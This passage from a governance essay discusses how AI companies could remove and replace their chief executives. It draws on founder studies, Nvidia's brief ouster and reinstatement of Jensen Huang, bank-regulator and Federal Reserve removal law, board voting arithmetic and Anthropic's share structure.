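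Founders are the most important case for AI, and two careful studies of them seem to contradict each other. In *Do Entrepreneurs Matter?* (2013), Sascha Becker and Hans Hvide studied what happened to companies in Norway after the deaths of more than 500 entrepreneurs. The companies did much worse, the damage lasted, and it was greater when the founder was highly educated. In *Founder Replacement and Startup Performance* (2018), Michael Ewens and Matt Marx found that replacing founders helps startups.

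Ewens and Marx studied founder replacement at start-ups financed by venture capital. In a simple comparison, start-ups that replaced a founder did worse, but investors are more likely to replace a founder whose company is already struggling. To account for this, Ewens and Marx used changes that 14 US states made between 1995 and 2016 to their laws on non-compete agreements, which stop people from leaving to work for a rival. When a state made these agreements easier to enforce, start-ups there had fewer outside executives to choose from, for reasons unrelated to the quality of their founders. Where this supply of executives determined whether a founder was replaced, replacement improved the company's performance. One objection is that non-compete laws also affect whether a start-up can hire engineers, which would change its performance regardless of who leads it.

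The availability of a successor may explain both findings. A founder's death removes them whether or not a replacement is available, while the replacements that Ewens and Marx could isolate went ahead because a suitable outsider was available. If so, losing a founder mainly hurts a company that has no good replacement at hand, and a board can prepare for that. California, where several leading AI companies are based, doesn't enforce non-compete agreements for employees, so a board there has plenty of candidates to approach, but its own staff are equally free to join competitors. Neither study measures safety, and investors who replace a founder to grow faster may be choosing the kind of leader a safety-minded board would avoid.

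### Eleven days at Nvidia

In November 2026 a much larger company, Nvidia, lost its founder with no known plan for replacing him. Jensen Huang had led it for 33 years when he admitted to an affair with a woman whom US intelligence agencies were investigating over ties to the Chinese government. On 11 November the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the board was preparing to oust him (The Straits Times, *Nvidia board preparing to oust CEO Jensen Huang after extramarital affairs*, 2026). CBS News cited two sources who said the same (*Nvidia's board preparing to oust CEO Jensen Huang, sources say*).

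The next day NVIDIA announced that Huang had resigned as president, chief executive and director. The company never described this as a dismissal, but Tian (2026), in *Nvidia’s board ousted Jensen Huang for a “lack of candor”*, treats it as one. The timing suggests that Huang resigned before the board could remove him, so it makes most sense to count this as a forced exit.

Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, kept her job and also became interim leader "until a permanent successor has been named". Harvey Jones, a director since 1993, became the company's first chair. AFP's *Who could replace Huang as Nvidia CEO?* (2026) notes that Nvidia had no known succession plan. *Who could replace Jensen Huang as Nvidia CEO?* (Cameron, 2026) quotes the law professor John Coffee, who thought that Huang had "seemingly deliberately refused to create any number two". If Coffee is right about the motive,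 this is the crown-prince problem in a company, but a founder might also keep an organisation flat because he thinks it works better that way.

Investors were frightened at first. The brokerage Bernstein had already halved its target for the share price. On the morning of the resignation, the shares opened 12% to 14% down, depending on the news agency, but by midday they were down only about 4%, according to Inquisitr's *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia names Colette Kress interim CEO* (2026). AsiaOne's *'Business as usual'* (2026) reports that by the following week the scandal as a whole had taken more than $700 billion off the company's value. This figure can't be used to estimate Huang's value to Nvidia, because investors were also worried that its chips had reached China illegally.

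Kress did well in her first public test. On 17 November, Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, about double the year before, and raised its growth forecast. The shares rose about 4% after hours. She said suppliers were backing the company fully, and its main manufacturer, TSMC, visited that week. But the quarter had ended on 25 October, while Huang was still in charge, so the revenue reflects demand for chips more than her performance. Estrada (2026), in *Nvidia’s earnings boom meets a governance test*, adds that the board had hired the search firm Heidrick & Struggles to look for a permanent chief executive inside and outside the company.

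Meanwhile, Huang's supporters were petitioning the board to bring him back. Evertiq's *Open letter demands Nvidia’s board bring back Jensen Huang* (2026) reports more than 150,000 signatures, of which the campaign attributed over 7,500 to current employees, though nobody could verify them. Huang's 3.58% of the shares was far too little to replace the board, but possibly enough to put his own candidates on the ballot at a shareholders' meeting, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Proxy Rules Set Conditions for Any Jensen Huang Board Nomination* (2026). He also said publicly that he would be honoured to return.

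On 23 November, Nvidia's board unanimously reinstated Jensen Huang. President Trump had pressed for this, and said afterwards that "the board decided to do what we wanted them to do" (Huamani and Madhani 2026, Associated Press). The shares rose by more than 30% that day, according to *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* (Varghese 2026). For a company worth close to $4 trillion, that would be a gain of over $1 trillion, more than the scandal had cost it. Some of the rise may reflect relief that the government was on Nvidia's side, rather than confidence in Huang.

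By the definition used for OpenAI, this was probably not institutional collapse. Nobody has reported a mass departure, suppliers stayed and customers kept ordering. The board reversed a decision that was holding up reasonably well, so it does not seem to have acted to save the company. In *Nvidia board joins Jensen Huang under scrutiny after reinstating embattled CEO*, Huamani and Chan (2026) quote Peter Cohan, a management professor, who argued that Huang had learned that "he can do anything he wants". The next threat to remove him will be harder to believe.

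The interim arrangement made the reversal easy. The top job was still open, so the board could give it back to Huang without dismissing anyone, and Kress remained finance chief. If a permanent successor had signed a contract on 12 November, the board would have had to break it to bring Huang back. It might have done so anyway under that much pressure, but it would have had to defend a second dismissal as well as Huang's return.

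NVIDIA also brought Huang back before finishing its own inquiry, and said that a committee of independent directors would continue investigating the foreign intelligence effort aimed at him. Some of the changes the board made in his absence remain, including a separate chair and a committee on national security and export controls. When he returned, the company also announced a search for a chief compliance officer. Unlike at OpenAI, no director had to give up a seat for him to return, although *NVIDIA's Board Is Reportedly Weighing a Shake-Up* (Pritchard, 2026) relays a report that the board may add or replace members.

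Kress's eleven days should give an AI laboratory only limited comfort. Nvidia sells chips that its engineers designed years earlier, to customers who have few alternatives, through factories that other companies run. A finance chief can keep that going for a while. A laboratory's value depends more on what its researchers do next month, and its interim leader might have to decide within weeks whether a new model is safe to release. Nvidia's board also answers to ordinary shareholders, with no trust or foundation that could have told the directors to hold firm. Having shares that trade daily sets Nvidia apart less than it did, since Anthropic is going public too.

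### Who keeps the list

The body that can remove the chief executive should keep the succession list itself, or give it to a committee of directors that excludes the chief executive. The chief executive knows the candidates best and should be able to propose names and object to others in writing. But a leader who can take names off the list will tend to take off the credible replacements.

A succession list that names offices instead of people doesn't by itself stop a chief executive from controlling who is next in line, because he usually decides who holds those offices. If he fears the head of research, he can appoint a different one. The US president can't dismiss the vice-president, and a company could copy this by requiring the chief executive to get consent from the body that can remove him before he appoints or dismisses whoever is first in line. He would then have to work with a senior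 colleague he can't dismiss alone, which would obviously make daily management harder. That seems acceptable for one post, though probably not for the whole executive team.

It is less clear whether the leader should see the list. A secret list protects the people on it from being sidelined, but it can't reassure staff and investors, and it may not stay secret for long. A company could publish which office the interim leader would come from and keep its candidates for the permanent job confidential. The designated interim leader is less of a threat to the chief executive if the rules bar interim leaders from the permanent job, which also removes most of the temptation that Chen and colleagues found.

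Barring interim leaders from the permanent job has a drawback, because the person best able to run the company in a crisis may also be the best permanent choice. The rule may also make it hard to find good people for the interim post. A board with a strong internal candidate could leave that person off the interim list and include a director or a retired executive instead. Ballinger and Marcel's result supports choosing the chair, as long as the chair isn't an ally of the departing leader.

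### Consent before anyone is angry

A succession plan can't rely on someone who has never agreed to serve. The body with the power to remove the leader can ask everyone on the succession list for written consent once a year. Because the request is routine, it doesn't reveal whether the body is considering a removal.

Someone who agrees in advance to serve as interim leader may still balk at replacing a colleague. Murati accepted the interim job at OpenAI the night before the announcement and still changed sides. Annual consent can't prevent that, but naming several successors in order limits the damage. If each person on the list has a 60% chance of serving when asked, one name gives the board a 60% chance of having an interim leader, and three names give it 94%. The second figure assumes that they decide independently, which is optimistic. In a revolt, the same loyalty or fear would probably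 affect all three, and a list made up entirely of the leader's lieutenants may be little better than a single name. At least one person on the list should therefore come from outside management.

People whose careers don't depend on the leader may also be steadier. Kress had reportedly resisted some of Huang's riskier financing deals, and nothing in the published accounts suggests she worked for his return.

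### How long, and until what

France has a useful model for interim leaders. Under Article 7 of its 1958 constitution, the president of the Senate takes over when the presidency falls vacant, and voters choose a new president 20 to 35 days later. In the meantime, the acting president can't call a referendum or dissolve the National Assembly, and the Assembly can't bring down the government. Alain Poher served as acting president twice, in 1969 and 1974. The rules allowed him to run for the permanent job, and he ran in 1969 but lost.

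A company can't hire a chief executive in 35 days unless it already has candidates, so three to six months is more realistic. Ballinger and Marcel's findings are a reason to stay near the lower end. The rules also have to specify what happens when the time runs out. If the appointment lapses, the old leader's allies on the board can obstruct the search and wait for a vacancy. It would be safer to let the removing body extend the term once, by a recorded vote, and then require it to appoint the best available candidate.

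Nvidia set no date, and nothing in its announcements stopped the board from giving the job back to Huang. A rule could bar a removed leader from returning until any open inquiry has reported and the removing body has published its reasons. The company could then still correct a mistake if the inquiry cleared the leader. The rule should cover resignations as well as dismissals, because Huang resigned and a rule that mentioned only removal would not have applied to him.

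### What an interim leader may not decide alone

An interim chief executive at OpenAI would presumably inherit the power to decide whether a *frontier model*, one of the most capable in the world, is safe enough to release. This might happen only days after the board dismissed the previous chief executive for using that power badly, while staff were watching for a sign that the company could still compete. That would be a bad time for one person to make the decision.

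The simplest rule lets an interim leader slow things down alone but requires a second approval to speed them up. Delaware law allows it, because officers have the duties that the bylaws or the board give them. A possible division looks like this:

| Decision | Interim leader's power |
|---|---|
| Pay staff, honour existing contracts, keep systems secure | Acts alone |
| Delay or withdraw a model, pause a training run | Acts alone and informs the removing body |
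| Release a frontier model, or start a much larger training run | Needs the removing body's written consent |
| Loosen safety rules, or dismiss the people who enforce them | Needs the removing body's written consent |
| Issue shares, or sign very large computing contracts | Needs a vote of the board |
| Rehire the removed leader, or sell or merge the company | Has no power to act; the board and the removing body must both agree |

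If the board itself removes the leader, as OpenAI's did in 2023, the rule in the last row requires only one vote. Such a company might require a larger majority instead.

Requiring the removing body's consent for releases delays them less than an outright ban, provided that the body has people who can assess a model quickly. A trust that meets four times a year and has no technical staff would in practice be imposing a ban. A ban would be simpler to write, but it would penalize the company for removing its leader, because competitors would keep launching models and the old leader's supporters could blame the board for every week of delay.

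These limits bind the interim leader more firmly than they bind outsiders. A supplier who signs a contract with someone calling herself chief executive may be able to enforce it, even if the bylaws denied her the power to sign. The company would have to tell its main suppliers and investors about the limits on the first day. It would also have to tell its engineers and security staff, who could release a model on her word alone.

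## Grounds, procedure and steps short of dismissal

Before an interim leader can take over, the removing body has to decide whether its reasons for dismissing the current leader are good enough, although ordinary company law doesn't require it to have any. A company can limit this freedom by allowing removal only for cause or by requiring a hearing. It can also let the removing body take *graduated measures*, which are steps short of dismissal such as halting a model release, suspending the leader or taking away particular powers.

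### At discretion or for cause

At most American companies, "cause" mainly determines whether a dismissed chief executive gets severance pay. The executive's contract lists grounds such as fraud or a serious crime, and the company owes severance if the board dismisses the executive for any other reason. The dismissal takes effect either way. But if the company's charter allows removal only for cause, a court can find that no cause existed and that the leader never lost the job.

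Discretionary removal is faster than removal on listed grounds, and it suits evidence like that against Altman, which concerned a pattern of behaviour more than any single event. But anyone who wants the leader's job can also use it if they have enough votes. When the grounds are listed, leaders know in advance which conduct will get them removed, and staff can recognise the reason when a removal happens. However, a leader with good lawyers can keep their conduct just outside the listed grounds.

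A 1957 Delaware case, *Campbell v. Loew's*, gives some idea of what "cause" means when a company hasn't defined it. Loew's, which owned MGM, had split into two factions, and its president asked shareholders to remove two hostile directors. Chancellor Collins Seitz ruled that a planned campaign of harassment that hurt the company could be cause, but that wanting to take control of the company or failing to cooperate with the president was not. He still would not let the company use the votes it had collected, because it had asked for them without giving the two directors a chance to answer the charges. A director whom a trust had appointed to an AI company's board could probably rely on this case if shareholders tried to remove him only for getting in management's way.

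### How regulators remove a banker

US bank regulators can remove an executive from a bank and ban that person from the industry. Under 12 U.S.C. 1818(e), they must separately prove misconduct, its effect and culpability. They can prove each element in any one of several ways.

| Test | What the regulator must show | A possible version for an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Misconduct | The banker broke a law, a final order or a written agreement with the regulator, followed an unsafe or unsound practice, or breached a fiduciary duty | The leader broke the company's safety rules or a written order of the board |
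| Effect | The bank lost money or probably will, its depositors' interests suffered or could suffer, or the banker gained | The conduct exposed outsiders to serious harm, or could have, or left the board unable to oversee the work |
| Culpability | The banker was personally dishonest, or showed wilful or continuing disregard for the bank's safety | The leader lied, or knowingly disregarded the danger |

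Because the regulator has to meet all three tests, a banker who loses a fortune through an honest mistake can keep the job, and so can one who tells a lie that has no effect. The wording of the effect test is probably the most useful part for an AI company. The test is met if depositors' interests could suffer, even if they haven't yet. If a board had to show actual damage, it could act against a dangerous leader only after the harm it wanted to prevent.

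The regulator starts by sending the banker written charges. A hearing before an administrative judge normally follows 30 to 60 days later, and a banker who doesn't appear counts as having consented to removal. The regulator then makes the final decision, which a federal appeals court can review. If the bank or its depositors need protection in the meantime, the regulator can suspend the banker at once, and the banker has ten days to ask a court to lift the suspension.

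The Supreme Court unanimously accepted suspension before a hearing in *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), which arose under a neighbouring provision for bankers facing criminal charges. Regulators had suspended James Mallen, the president of a small Iowa bank, after a grand jury indicted him for making false statements. He might have had to wait 90 days for a decision. The Court thought this was fair partly because an independent grand jury had already found probable cause. An AI company could similarly require an outside lawyer to confirm, before a suspension or within two days of it, that there is evidence for the charges.

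These cases can take far longer than the statute suggests. One regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, charged Claudia Russ Anderson, a former risk executive at Wells Fargo, in January 2020 and banned her five years later. An AI company could not leave an interim leader in charge for that long. Regulators can also withstand a long dispute more easily than a board can, because they don't need the banker's colleagues to keep working.

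### Power first, argument later

Section 4 of the US Constitution's Twenty-fifth Amendment covers a president who is unable to do the job but won't or can't say so. If the vice-president and a majority of the cabinet declare in writing that the president is unable to serve, the vice-president takes over the president's powers immediately. The president can reclaim them by declaring that he or she is able to serve. The vice-president and cabinet then have four days to object, and if they do, Congress has 21 days to decide. The president gets the powers back unless two-thirds of each house votes that the president is unable to serve.

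It therefore takes far fewer people to transfer power for a few weeks than to keep it from the president for good. The president stays in office throughout and loses only its powers. Most scholars think the vice-president remains in charge during the four days, though the text could be clearer. A company that borrows the idea should state who is in charge at each stage.

A company could let four of seven directors suspend the chief executive during an inquiry but require five to dismiss him. If they hadn't dismissed him by a set deadline, he would return. This would give him a strong incentive to cooperate with an inquiry that might clear him, and the directors a strong incentive to finish it. However, the leader's allies could stall until the suspension lapses, so the directors would need the power to extend the deadline once if they can show that somebody obstructed the inquiry.

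Nobody has used section 4 of the 25th Amendment, so there is no evidence on how well it works in a dispute. In January 2021, after a crowd of President Trump's supporters attacked the Capitol, the House of Representatives asked Vice-President Mike Pence to use it. He refused, arguing that the amendment was meant for incapacity, not punishment. The procedure could not begin without him, and he owed his place on the ticket to Trump. The president can also dismiss cabinet members before they sign the declaration that he is unable to serve. A company that required the chief operating officer's consent to suspend the chief executive would have the same weakness.

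### Central banks, on paper and in practice

Many countries give central bank governors fixed terms and allow their removal only for cause, because governments are tempted to cut interest rates before elections. AI companies might copy this protection for the people who oversee the leader.

Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti (1992) tested whether such laws work in *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*. They scored the central bank laws of up to 72 countries and counted how often governors changed. Greater legal independence was associated with lower inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones, where rapid turnover of governors was associated with higher inflation. Argentina's governors had a legal term of four years but lasted about one year on average, because by custom they resigned when the government or even the finance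 minister changed.

Later research suggests that high turnover may be partly a consequence of inflation. *Does High Inflation Cause Central Bankers to Lose Their Job?* (Dreher, Sturm and de Haan, 2008) found that high inflation makes central bankers more likely to lose their jobs. *Replacing a "Disobedient" Central Bank Governor with a "Docile" One* (Vuletin and Zhu, 2011) traced the link between turnover and inflation mainly to cases in which the government removed a governor early and installed an ally. In Turkey, President Erdoğan dismissed three governors between July 2019 and March 2021. The lira fell by as much as 15% after the last dismissal, which followed a rise in interest rates.

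Low turnover can also mislead, since a governor who does whatever the government wants may stay for decades. For an AI company, the research suggests looking at how overseers actually leave and who replaces them, as well as at the protections in the charter. For example, a chief executive might privately press a trustee to resign, and no one would have to show cause.

### What "cause" meant in Trump v. Cook

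In August 2025, President Trump tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. A housing official had accused her of describing two homes as her main residence in mortgage documents from 2021, before she joined the Fed. She denied fraud and sued, and the lower courts kept her in office.

In *Trump v. Cook*, decided five to four on 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court rejected both sides' definitions of "cause". The government wanted it to include any concern about a governor's conduct, ability, fitness or competence. Cook wanted to limit it to a few causes found in other statutes, such as neglect of duty, which would have excluded anything she did before taking office. The majority chose a "substantial threshold" that depends partly on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's duties. The majority also asked whether the reason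 given really shows that someone is unfit, or whether the president just wants a "more congenial" replacement. Vuletin and Zhu found a similar distinction in the inflation data.

The majority did not decide whether Cook's alleged conduct met its threshold. She won at this stage because Trump had not given her an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline. The Court treated these as the minimum, and without them the dismissal was void from the start. The Court did not require a trial or even a meeting, and thought an exchange of documents could be enough.

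A footnote left the president free to try again. In August the White House sent Fed governor Lisa Cook a new letter and gave her until the 26th to answer (Tucker and Wiseman, *Trump tries again to fire Fed governor Lisa Cook*, 2026). Her lawyers replied that any error was "an entirely inadvertent oversight" (Axios, *Fed governor Lisa Cook*, 2026). Trump then set up a three-member committee of inquiry, made up of his chief economic adviser, his choice for labour secretary and an agency head he had appointed. Cook's lawyer called the committee a "façade" for a decision already made (ABC News, *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing*, 2026). Her hearing is set for 14 December (Talking Points Memo, *Fed Governor Lisa Cook Won’t Attend ‘Unfair Hearing’ in Surreal, SCOTUS-Caused Performance*, 2026), and the committee has reserved the right to count her absence against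 her.

Cook is still in her post more than 15 months after the first attempt to dismiss her. For a central bank, that is largely what the protection is for. If an AI company's chief executive had the same protection, the board might have to leave someone it considered dangerous in charge for over a year while a court examined its reasons. Allowing removal only for cause therefore suits trustees and independent directors much better than it suits the leader they oversee.

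The case also shows how much depends on the undefined word "cause", which the president, Cook and the majority each read differently. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) notes that Congress could still list specific causes and set out how a hearing should work. A company can do both when it writes its charter. It has added reason to do so because the majority based its high threshold on the Fed's unusual history, and a Delaware court might read the word quite differently in a company's charter.

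### Grounds an AI company could use

Even a company whose board can dismiss the chief executive for any reason can benefit from a list of grounds. For dismissals on a listed ground, the company could require fewer board votes and withhold severance pay. The grounds below are drafts, and each has an obvious loophole.

| Ground | How a leader could get around it | Wording that makes this harder |
|---|---|---|
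| Misleading the board about safety tests | Let a deputy report, and avoid learning the details | Before each release, the leader signs a list of the tests run, the failures and anything left untested, and must correct it within three days of learning of an error |
| Overriding a release halt | Call the release a preview, or restrict it to business partners or the company's own staff | A halt covers all use outside a named test team |
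| Obstructing an inquiry or punishing staff who raise concerns | Reorganise a team so that its critics lose their jobs for some other reason | During an inquiry and for a year afterwards, dismissing safety staff needs the removing body's consent |
| Breaking the company's safety rules | Change the rules first | Any loosening of the rules needs the removing body's consent |
| Exposing the public to serious danger | Dispute the size of a danger that nobody can measure | The board gives a written order to stop, and disobeying the order is the ground |

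Vague grounds help leaders evade dismissal, and boards can abuse them too. No chief executive tells the directors everything, so a ground such as "giving the board incomplete information" would let them dismiss any chief executive. Separate tests like the bank regulators' would help prevent this. The ground should apply only if a reasonable director would have wanted the missing information before approving the release, and if the leader knew it was missing or deliberately avoided finding out.

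Public danger is the ground for dismissal that safety-minded founders care about most, but it is also the hardest to draft. The directors and the leader may disagree in good faith about whether a model is dangerous, and no court could settle the disagreement. If the board first orders the leader to stop, dismissal then depends only on whether the leader obeyed. But the directors have to commit themselves in writing before they can be sure they are right, and a leader who obeys the letter of each order while creating new dangers elsewhere could never be dismissed on this ground.

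If the draft ground covered only misleading the board, it would not apply to what Altman allegedly told Murati about OpenAI's safety review of GPT-4 Turbo, because she was an officer and not a director. The ground should therefore also cover misleading anyone who runs a safety review or decides on its results. Even then, the directors would have had to establish what Altman said, whether he knew it was false and whether the model skipped the review.

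Under the Supreme Court's approach in Cook's case, the relevance of private conduct would depend on its link to the job. An affair alone would seldom justify dismissing a chief executive, but an affair with someone intelligence agencies are investigating might, if the company makes technology that foreign governments want.

No list of grounds will cover every case, so the board should keep a power to dismiss without a listed ground, perhaps by a larger majority. The charter could also make the board's finding on a ground final if the directors reached it honestly, though a court would probably still intervene if they acted in bad faith. It could further provide that a procedural mistake entitles the leader to money but not to the job. Otherwise, one missed deadline could give a dangerous leader a basis for claiming the job back.

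### Notice, reply and inquiry

Holding a hearing before the decision gives the leader time to delete messages or gather allies, but a later hearing can look like a formality because somebody else is already doing the job. Suspending the leader first reduces both problems. By the standard in Cook's case, a few pages of charges and evidence and a short period for a written reply could be enough for a fair process.

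An AI company might use this timetable. On the day of the suspension, the leader receives the charges and the main evidence. He loses access to the company's systems but keeps his pay and can see the documents he needs for his defence. He has ten days to reply in writing. An outside investigator reports within 30 days, and the directors vote within 45. If naming an employee as a witness would expose them to retaliation, the investigator can question the employee and ask the leader's questions for him, although this makes it harder for him to challenge the testimony.

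The company should choose the investigator before any dispute begins. If the accusing directors choose one during it, the leader can make the same complaint that Cook's lawyers made about the White House committee. If a new board chooses one after the leader has returned, as happened with WilmerHale, the old directors can complain instead. The trust or foundation could keep a short list of law firms and technical experts who do no other work for the company. The list needs technical experts because a lawyer can find out who lied but may not be able to tell whether a safety test was adequate.

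A rule that keeps every director with a possible bias out of the vote can leave too few to decide. Of OpenAI's six directors in 2023, Altman and Brockman could not have judged Altman impartially, Sutskever had written the case against him, and Altman had reportedly wanted Toner off the board. Excluding all four would have left only D'Angelo and McCauley, when removal needed four votes. A better rule would exclude the leader and anyone facing the same charges, and let a director who is also a witness vote only if somebody else has investigated. If fewer than, say, four directors remained, the removing body could name substitutes. Quarrels with the leader shouldn't disqualify a director, because a leader could then disqualify critics by starting quarrels with them.

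Each director should also write down their view of the evidence before the board discusses it. Directors who have done so are less likely just to follow the most confident speaker, and the record would help if the leader sued. For the same reason, the directors should preserve the evidence itself rather than send it by disappearing email, as Sutskever did.

A listed ground also makes it easier to explain a suspension publicly. The company can say, for example, that it has suspended the chief executive while it investigates whether he overrode a release halt, that no product in use is affected, and when it expects the result. Calling the charge an allegation reduces the risk that he will sue for defamation. If the evidence describes how to misuse a model, the company can withhold it and let the investigator confirm that it exists.

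### How many votes

Suppose that seven directors have to judge whether a leader is dangerous, and that each is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that exactly *k* of them vote to remove a dangerous leader is

C(7, k) × 0.7^k × 0.3^(7−k)

where C(7, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* directors out of seven. Adding up the cases with at least four votes gives 87%. For a safe leader, each director votes wrongly with probability 0.3, and the same sum gives 13%. The table compares this with other assumptions.

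| Rule and assumption | Dangerous leader removed | Safe leader removed |
|---|---|---|
| Four votes | 87% | 13% |
| Five votes | 65% | 3% |
| Four votes, two directors always back the leader | 53% | 3% |
| Four votes, two directors always oppose the leader | 97% | 47% |
| Four or five votes, all directors rely on one report | 70% | 30% |
| Five votes after an inquiry makes each director right 85% of the time | 93% | 0.1% |

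Requiring a fifth vote nearly eliminates wrongful removals, but the board then fails to remove about one dangerous leader in three. Two directors loyal to the leader are worse, because they protect a safe leader as well as the five-vote rule does but let a dangerous one survive almost half the time. With both the five-vote rule and two loyalists, the other five directors would all have to agree, and the board would remove a dangerous leader only 17% of the time.

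The best threshold depends on how many accused leaders are dangerous. If one in ten is, 44% of removals under the four-vote rule are correct, compared with 71% under the five-vote rule. The four-vote rule is still better if leaving a dangerous leader in charge is at least about four times as bad as dismissing a safe one. Someone who fears an AI catastrophe would put the ratio much higher, but someone who thinks most accusations are power struggles would want the fifth vote.

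All of this assumes that directors make their mistakes independently, but real directors read the same papers, hear from the same executives and talk to one another. If all seven accept one report that is right 70% of the time, raising the threshold achieves nothing. Suppose that this happens in half of all cases and that the directors judge independently in the rest. The five-vote rule then removes a safe leader 16% of the time, not 3%. OpenAI's four directors were close to the worst case because they relied heavily on Murati. A leader who controls what the board hears can produce the opposite error, in which all the directors wrongly think that he is safe.

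High thresholds can also change how people vote. *Convicting the Innocent* (Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, 1998) models juries that must be unanimous to convict. A juror who realises that one vote matters only if all the others want to convict may take that as evidence of guilt and vote to convict despite private doubts. Unanimity can then convict more innocent people than a simple majority would. The effect is weaker when jurors talk openly before voting, as directors usually do, but a board shouldn't assume that requiring a larger majority always makes a wrongful dismissal less likely.

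Holding an inquiry does more good than requiring a fifth vote. If the inquiry raises each director's accuracy from 70% to 85%, a board that suspends with four votes and dismisses with five would remove about 81% of dangerous leaders and almost no safe ones, assuming errors in the two votes are unrelated. It would still suspend 13% of safe leaders, which is a serious drawback if a suspension can set off a revolt. The 85% figure is a guess, but the benefit is plausible because an investigator can supply evidence that no director had before.

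### Steps short of dismissal

A board can often reduce the danger without dismissing the leader. It can halt a release, as a committee at OpenAI can, or require a second person to approve large training runs. It can also take the safety team out of the leader's control, set him targets, or suspend him.

In the earlier example on credible threats, the expected loss was 100 if the leader stayed, removal caused a disruption of 20, and a reversal added 60. Suppose that halting a release adds a loss of 5 but reduces the expected loss from keeping the leader to 40, for a total of 45. An attempted removal leads to a loss of 20 if it holds and 180 if it fails, so it is better than the halt only if the directors are at least 84% sure that it will hold. Few boards could be so confident. If the leader then overrides the halt, the expected loss returns to 100, and removal makes sense if it is more likely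 to hold than to fail. The directors could also show the staff a clear act of disobedience, which OpenAI's directors could not.

A halt works only if the board would notice a violation. It does little about a leader who deceives the directors, since they would rely on him to tell them whether he had complied. Targets have a similar weakness, as Sutskever argued in Altman's case.

The main objection to graduated measures is that they warn the leader. A chief executive who learns that the board has doubts about him can lobby investors, promise jobs and shares to key staff, or get directors replaced before the next vote. In 2025, Market Basket's directors suspended their chief executive before he could respond in these ways, and his later dismissal was not reversed. But the holders of most of the shares supported them, and OpenAI's directors had no comparable support.

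So the order of the steps matters. If the danger comes from a particular model and the leader has been honest about it, the board can start with a halt, because warning him does little harm and he may well agree. If the charge is deception, or if he can replace directors, the board should suspend him first and at the same time take away his power to hire, dismiss, promise shares or address the whole staff. The company's rules should also freeze the board's membership at that moment. The rules can't stop him from calling his friends, but in the example, removal would still be worth attempting if the chance that it holds fell from 80% to 60% and the expected loss stayed at 100.

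Suspension can become a way to dismiss someone without proving anything. In 2018 Latvia's anti-corruption agency barred the governor of the country's central bank, Ilmārs Rimšēvičs, from his duties while it investigated him for bribery. European law lets a government remove a governor only for serious misconduct or if he no longer meets the conditions for the job. Latvia argued that a temporary ban was not a removal. The European Court of Justice disagreed in 2019, since governments could otherwise pressure governors by suspending them. It annulled the ban because Latvia had not produced enough evidence. At an AI company, a board that lacks the votes to dismiss a leader could keep them out by renewing a suspension every month. The rules should therefore cap the total length of a suspension, count repeated suspensions on the same evidence as one, and require the board to dismiss or reinstate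 the leader when the time is up.

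## What the governing documents of AI companies now say

Directors who suspend or dismiss a chief executive may then have to defend their own seats. *Counter-removal* is the power of founders, shareholders or others to replace or abolish the body that removed the leader. For years before Anthropic went public, outsiders could only guess how counter-removal worked there, because the agreement behind the company's trust was secret. The company filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026, and on 20 November Anthropic (2026) announced that it had closed an offering of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, worth about $94 billion.

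### Anthropic's two special shares

Anthropic has five classes of stock. Two of the classes have only one share each, and the holders of those two shares can together choose the whole board.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds the company's Class T share. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), this share generally lets the trustees elect and remove a majority of the directors, currently four of seven. It carries no vote on ordinary shareholder business and no right to profits. Anthropic created the trust because being a public benefit corporation allows its directors to weigh the public interest but doesn't make them accountable to the public.

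Founder LLC, which holds the Class F share, belongs to seven co-founders: Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president and board chair; and five others. The share carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder business, including the election of the three directors the trust doesn't choose. Issuing more stock can't reduce that percentage.

Everyone else has much less say. Buyers of the listed Class A shares split the other 49.9% of the votes, and Anthropic warns them that they generally can't affect the outcome of a vote. Business partners such as Amazon and Google mostly hold Class N shares, which carry votes only where the law requires them. Employees other than the co-founders get Class E shares, which have no financial value and carry votes on only a few matters.

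The founders' votes don't depend on how much of the company they own. Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that each founder could give away 98% of their shares and keep a say over the controlling vote. All seven have pledged to give away 80%. On Lichtenberg's figures, they together own roughly a tenth of the company now and would own about 2% after those gifts.

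In September 2026, Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve the founders' share. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* compares that share to the arrangement at Palantir, a data-analysis company whose three founders control just under half the votes through a special class of stock.

According to *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026), any four of the seven founders can decide how to cast the Class F votes. If no majority agrees, the votes are divided in the same proportions as the public's Class A votes. With seven founders, this would require an abstention or a choice between more than two options, but it becomes more likely if one founder leaves, because the other six could split evenly. Outside investors would then decide the election of three directors. A disagreement among the founders, perhaps over the chief executive himself,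 could therefore give part of the decision to the investors from whom the Class F share is supposed to protect the company.

The Class F share disappears once the number of founders in the LLC, out of the original seven, has been below three for 90 days. While only three remain, two of them can cast 50.1% of the votes, and those two could be the Amodeis.

After that, Anthropic will have a classified, or *staggered*, board. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the directors will divide into three groups of similar size and serve three-year terms, so only one group will come up for election each year. Companies once widely used staggered boards to resist hostile takeovers, because a buyer with most of the shares still needs two annual elections to win a majority of the board. A staggered board would add rather little at Anthropic while the trust exists, since the buyer could never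 win more than three of the seven seats. It would matter much more if the Class T share no longer existed either. Anthropic has planned for that case too, and its directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit provisions.

A staggered board can also hinder the body with the power of removal. Delaware's default rule for such boards would require a trust to show cause before removing its own directors, unless the charter lets it remove them without cause.

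### How the board could dismiss Anthropic's chief executive

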